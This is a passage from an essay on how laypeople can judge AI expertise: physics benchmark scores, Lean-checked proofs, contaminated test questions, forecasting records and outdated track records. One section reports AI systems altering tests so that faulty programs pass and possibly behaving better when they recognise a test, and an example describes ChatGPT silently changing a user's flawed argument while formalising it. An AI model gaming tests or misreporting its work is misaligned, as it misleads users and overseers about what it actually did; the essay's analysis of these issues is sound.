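Our patient can deal with the last situation by telling the system about the fainting spell she forgot to mention. The first is harder, because she may not know whether anyone has tested the system on irregular heartbeats. Lange thought in 2025 that few systems would easily meet his standards. He said some could come close, such as narrow-purpose medical imaging systems that have had rigorous clinical testing, and some closely audited systems in finance and engineering.

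Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, notes that many philosophers think scientists have to trust each other as well as rely on each other, and that we can trust only agents who are accountable for what they do. A patient can report a careless cardiologist to the licensing body, but she can't discipline a chatbot. That may be a reason to want a doctor involved, but a chatbot's track record can still support relying on it. Most people rely on the computer models behind a weather forecast without trusting them in this sense.

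### Better than whom, at what, and in which version?

The physics test *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to apply the definition of expertise as superior epistemic power to an AI system. It contains 50 problems from working physicists, who had solved them without publishing the answers. A world expert without AI could typically solve one in about a day or less. Each answer was a number or list of numbers that was hard to guess. Five AI systems tried every problem once with web access and once without.

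| System | Solved with web access | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 |
| Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Every system faced all 50 problems, so Astra's power on this list is 0.98, which would pass any sensible threshold. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems. Suppose a specialist in holography, which relates theories of gravity to theories without it, could solve only the five holography problems. Her power on the whole list would be 0.10, but on those five she would tie with Astra, which solved them all.

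These problems also all involved using known methods to extend a known result. Chandra and colleagues think physicists are still better at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a simpler one when the first proves too hard, though they admit they can't measure this. So Astra was superior to every physicist across this list and at least equal to specialists on calculations in their own fields, but the test didn't measure whether it could run a research programme.

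The scores are less reliable for ranking the systems themselves. Astra solved every problem that Opus solved, and three more. If the two were equally good, three differences would all favour the same system one time in four. GLM did better without the web largely because an early sign error in its run with the web spread through a set of linked problems. Related questions also distort the scores of experts on Cooke's panels.

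Bell thinks that choosing between two AI systems is much like choosing between two human experts, partly because a track record means exactly the same in both cases. The comparison seems right for track records, but it can fail when a layperson relies on agreement between systems. Without web access, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek all made the same mistake on the problem that needed adapting: they calculated the lengths of curves instead of the areas of surfaces. A layperson who asked all three might have thought she had three independent opinions. Systems trained on much the same books and papers may share errors for the same reason as people who had the same teacher.

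### Reading a letter that nobody could decode

Some AI results are hard to find but easy to verify, like the factors of 10,403. Suppose an AI system decodes an old letter in cipher that everyone who tried had failed to read. Anyone who knows the language and has the key can check the result by picking a line, applying the key to each symbol and seeing whether the resulting letters form words.

A layperson checking an AI system's decipherment of an old letter should not rely on the decoded text alone, because the system can write a convincing letter without deciphering anything. The key also needs to be much simpler than the letter. If every symbol occurred only once, somebody could make the letter say anything by choosing a meaning for each symbol. But if a key of only 50 symbols turns a letter 1,000 symbols long into sensible sentences throughout, the result can hardly be a coincidence.

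### Proofs that a computer has checked

An ordinary mathematical proof gives a layperson no such help. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry that goes back to a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946. MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026), a memo from a research institute concerned with AI risk, cites prominent mathematicians who verified the proof, but everyone else had to take their word for it.

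Proof checkers reduce what a layperson must take on trust. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A core program called the kernel checks each proof. According to *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), a proof that passes is guaranteed to establish its statement, and nobody has to read it.

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, completed the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, using about fourteen million lines of code. Reading that code at one line a second, without stopping, would take more than five months. But the theorem itself is short: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. With a little help, a layperson could recognise that statement in the code, and she would then need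 to trust only the proof-checking program and whoever ran it.

She would also need to know that the proof has no gaps. Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and add assumptions of their own. Searching the code for "sorry" is easy, but finding every added assumption takes a further check, which someone who knows Lean can run quickly.

A complete proof can still establish less than people think. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a study of 100 conjectures, warns that code can pass Lean's check even if it proves something weaker than intended or its conditions can never be met. For example, "every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7" is true because no such numbers exist. Some of the study's results are counterexamples that readers can check by hand, and its appendix describes these as the study's strongest evidence.

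Conditions that no object can meet are a practical concern in advanced mathematics. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) formalises part of its proof in code, and acknowledges that the code contains no example of an object that meets the geometric conditions.

### When only specialists can read the statement

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and the version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, has about a million lines. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five physicists from outside the company checked that the Lean code matched the problem, and on November 10 they said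 they were satisfied. They also said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. They could rely on Lean to check the reasoning, but someone who knew the physics had to compare the code with the problem.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist and critic of the announcement, complains in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee's assessments of this material mainly check that the code agrees with the written claims. But that is the part of the work Lean can't do, so it seems a sensible use of five experts.

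Woit's more serious objection, in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, is that OpenAI proved a weak kind of existence that the official statement of the problem rules out. The official text does exclude "weak-existence (compactness)" unless other techniques also establish properties of the resulting theory. Roughly, a compactness argument shows that a theory with the right origins exists but reveals little about its properties.

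This dispute is about what the problem asks for, not whether the proof is correct, so a layperson can't settle it by running Lean. But she can find out that Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote the problem. Jaffe is on the committee, as Woit himself reports in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, and Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone". It would be surprising if both had overlooked an exclusion they wrote themselves. This is a good reason to side with the committee, but it is the old kind of reason, based on who the experts are.

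In physics, a correct theorem may still fail to describe the world. *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (2026) uses mathematics that was checked in Lean, but cautions that much can go wrong in physics even when a conclusion follows from its assumptions.

### A correct theorem with a doubtful explanation

A checked theorem can also come with a written proof that nobody has checked. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example, in which someone tries to prove that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, but wrongly factorises it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². Anyone can see the mistake by setting *x* to 0, which gives 1 in the first expression and −1 in the second. A user gave this argument to ChatGPT and asked for a Lean version. The code passed because the chatbot had used the correct factors, (*x*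 − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change. A user who saw only that the code passed could easily have concluded that the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important case. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. At one step, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. The paper and the Lean proof also reach some results by different arguments.

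The theorem is still proved, because the Lean code contains its own proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether such a breakdown is possible can rely on the code, but a student who wants to learn why should be more careful with the paper.

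Specialists increasingly use checked proofs the way laypeople do. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an AI proof of a result he had been hoping to prove since 2016. He presumes the proof is correct and mentions that there is supposedly a Lean version.

### When the answer key is wrong

The physicists who set the 50 problems had no proof checker, so they compared the systems' answers with their own. Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* reports that Astra at first seemed to have solved nearly 90% of the problems. The organisers showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, and Astra replied that the humans had made the mistakes. The experts rechecked their work, found subtle errors and corrected them.

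If "nearly 90%" means 44 or 45 problems, Astra's answers differed from the answer key on five or six, and the key was wrong on all but one of them. A layperson who trusted the original marks would have thought Astra much less reliable than it was.

She might worry that the system had persuaded the organisers to accept wrong corrections. That seems unlikely, because specialists checked the corrections, and they were admitting errors in their own solutions. It is harder to rule out errors that the experts and Astra had both made, because the experts had a reason to recheck only the answers on which Astra disagreed with them. Two independent solvers would rarely arrive at the same wrong number, but some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so not all of the solutions were independent.

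### Research that nobody knows how to mark

Suvrat Raju, one of the organisers, told Understanding AI that he doesn't plan a second version of the test, because people had already contributed the hardest problems they could. He said they could go on asking about open research, but that this wouldn't be an evaluation.

Chandra and colleagues have observed that AI systems asked for new research problems dwell on details that a human might find uninteresting. But physicists don't entirely agree about which problems are interesting, and others may have had better experiences with AI. A layperson who hears one physicist praise a system's ideas and another dismiss them is in the same position as the patient with two cardiologists.

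Some research produces a result that other people can measure, such as a faster program. In those cases, a layperson should look for that measurement rather than rely on the AI system's own account of what it achieved.

Because open research is hard to mark, the most impressive records come from questions with definite answers. A layperson who extends those records to questions without definite answers is doing something like weighting experts by seed questions from the wrong field. Our patient's question about her heartbeat has an answer, but she can't check it this week, and a system's success with black holes is little evidence of how well it would answer her question.

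### Questions the system has seen before

An AI system may do well on a test because its training data contained the answers. Suppose a model has seen 40 of the 100 questions on a test and gets all of those right, along with half of the rest. It scores 70%, but on new questions it would score only 50%.

Chandra and colleagues found strong signs that the leading models remember a great deal. Astra and Opus each solved 46 of the problems without the web, although many of these relied on formulas from papers the models couldn't look up. Such memory is useful in a research assistant, but it makes any published question a poor test of reasoning. Chandra and colleagues therefore used unpublished answers, but they still can't rule out leaks through the AI tools that some contributors had used. They have now published their problems, so a high score from a later model will be weaker evidence of reasoning.

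A layperson can't tell from a score whether a model saw the answers during training. She can ask whether the answers were public before training ended, and who made sure that they weren't. Mathematicians built a test called First Proof from unpublished research problems. Anthropic (2026) welcomed it as genuinely held out from training, but added that how the systems solved the problems matters a lot. If people chose the best of many attempts, for instance, the score would partly reflect their judgment.

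Forecasts give her better protection, because no training data can contain next month's election results. She can ask a system for probabilities, write them down with the date, and later calculate its Brier score and compare it with a baseline or with human forecasters' scores on the same questions. She should ignore forecasts of events that happened before the model's training ended, or whose outcomes it could look up.

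### Passing by cheating, and behaving well for the examiner

A system can also pass a test without doing the task. Suppose it completes 50 of 100 programming jobs, and in 25 of the others alters the test so that its faulty program passes. It will appear to have completed 75. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

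Whether a layperson would notice cheating depends on what she receives. If she asked for a program that sorts her photographs, she can see whether it sorts them. If she receives only a report that the program passed its tests, she can't tell honest work from cheating, and would need someone else to run a test that the system had no opportunity to alter.

A system might also behave better when it recognises a test than it does in ordinary use. Good test results would then be weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, much as a surgeon's published death rate may be poor evidence about operations that don't count towards it.

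A layperson can't see whether an AI system has recognised a test. But she has an advantage over professional testers, because her everyday questions don't look like tests. A list of the answers she later manages to check will give her a small record of how the system behaves in ordinary use. Since ordinary use involves few strong incentives to cheat, the record is better evidence of accuracy than of honesty.

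### Uneven ability and expired records

AI systems often fail at tasks that are easier than others they can do in the same field, whereas people expect someone who can do the harder tasks to manage the easier ones. On 29 physics tasks in *PHYRD* (2026), the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 140 out of 153 points, or about 92%. In high-energy physics, it scored 7 out of 7 on one task and 2 out of 6 on another. DeepSeek v4 Pro had a lower total, 130 points, but scored 4 out of 6 on the second task.

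A layperson would probably not notice such a weak spot, because a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. A track record in a narrow domain helps, as it did with the two cardiologists, but even "high-energy physics" is too broad here. The best she can do is look for results on questions very similar to hers, though questions that seem similar to her may differ in how difficult they are for the system.

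She also has to check that the record belongs to the system she is using. Leading models could solve about 60% of the physics problems when Raju presented preliminary results in September 2026. By October, a newer model had solved 98%. Last year's record is still good evidence about a cardiologist, but it may describe an AI model that its maker has since replaced.

New models usually do better on average, so an old record will often understate what a system can do now. But an average can rise while the score on one task falls, which matters to someone who relies on the system for that task. A layperson can often find the model's name and version easily and check whether they match those in the published results. Changes to the tools around a model are harder to notice and, judging by GLM's two scores, can matter too. As a precaution, she can keep about ten old questions whose answers she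 knows and ask them again after each update. If the system suddenly gets several wrong, something has changed, although ten questions are too few to reveal a small decline.

### Authors who may not understand their own papers

AI systems have also made human experts harder to recognise. Chandra and colleagues mention people with no formal mathematical training who used AI to solve open mathematical problems. Such a result may be correct and valuable, but it is no longer good evidence that the person credited with it knows any mathematics. The same problem arises with Max and his friend Andrew, but AI now makes that kind of help available to anybody.

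Suppose a hiring committee thinks there is a 20% chance that a candidate is an expert in some field. If 80% of experts and 2% of other candidates could produce a certain kind of paper, seeing one should raise the committee's confidence to about 91%. If AI systems let 40% of other candidates produce one, seeing it should raise the committee's confidence to only about 33%.

Teachers have a similar difficulty. Chandra and colleagues say that until recently some of their 50 problems might have suited new researchers as a first project. They no longer think it appropriate to set such problems unless everyone understands that the purpose is to work through them, not to get the result.

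A hiring committee could give more weight to what candidates published before AI systems could do such work, because an older paper is still about as good a sign of its author's ability as it was when it appeared. The committee could also ask each candidate to give a talk explaining their recent papers.

Talks should help, but a candidate can rehearse an explanation that an AI system has written. If 90% of the experts and 30% of the others could give a convincing talk, hearing one would raise the committee's confidence from 33% to 60%. Unrehearsed questions would probably distinguish the experts better. Max could learn a ten-minute talk from Andrew, but he would struggle without his phone if a mathematician asked him what happens when one of the assumptions fails.
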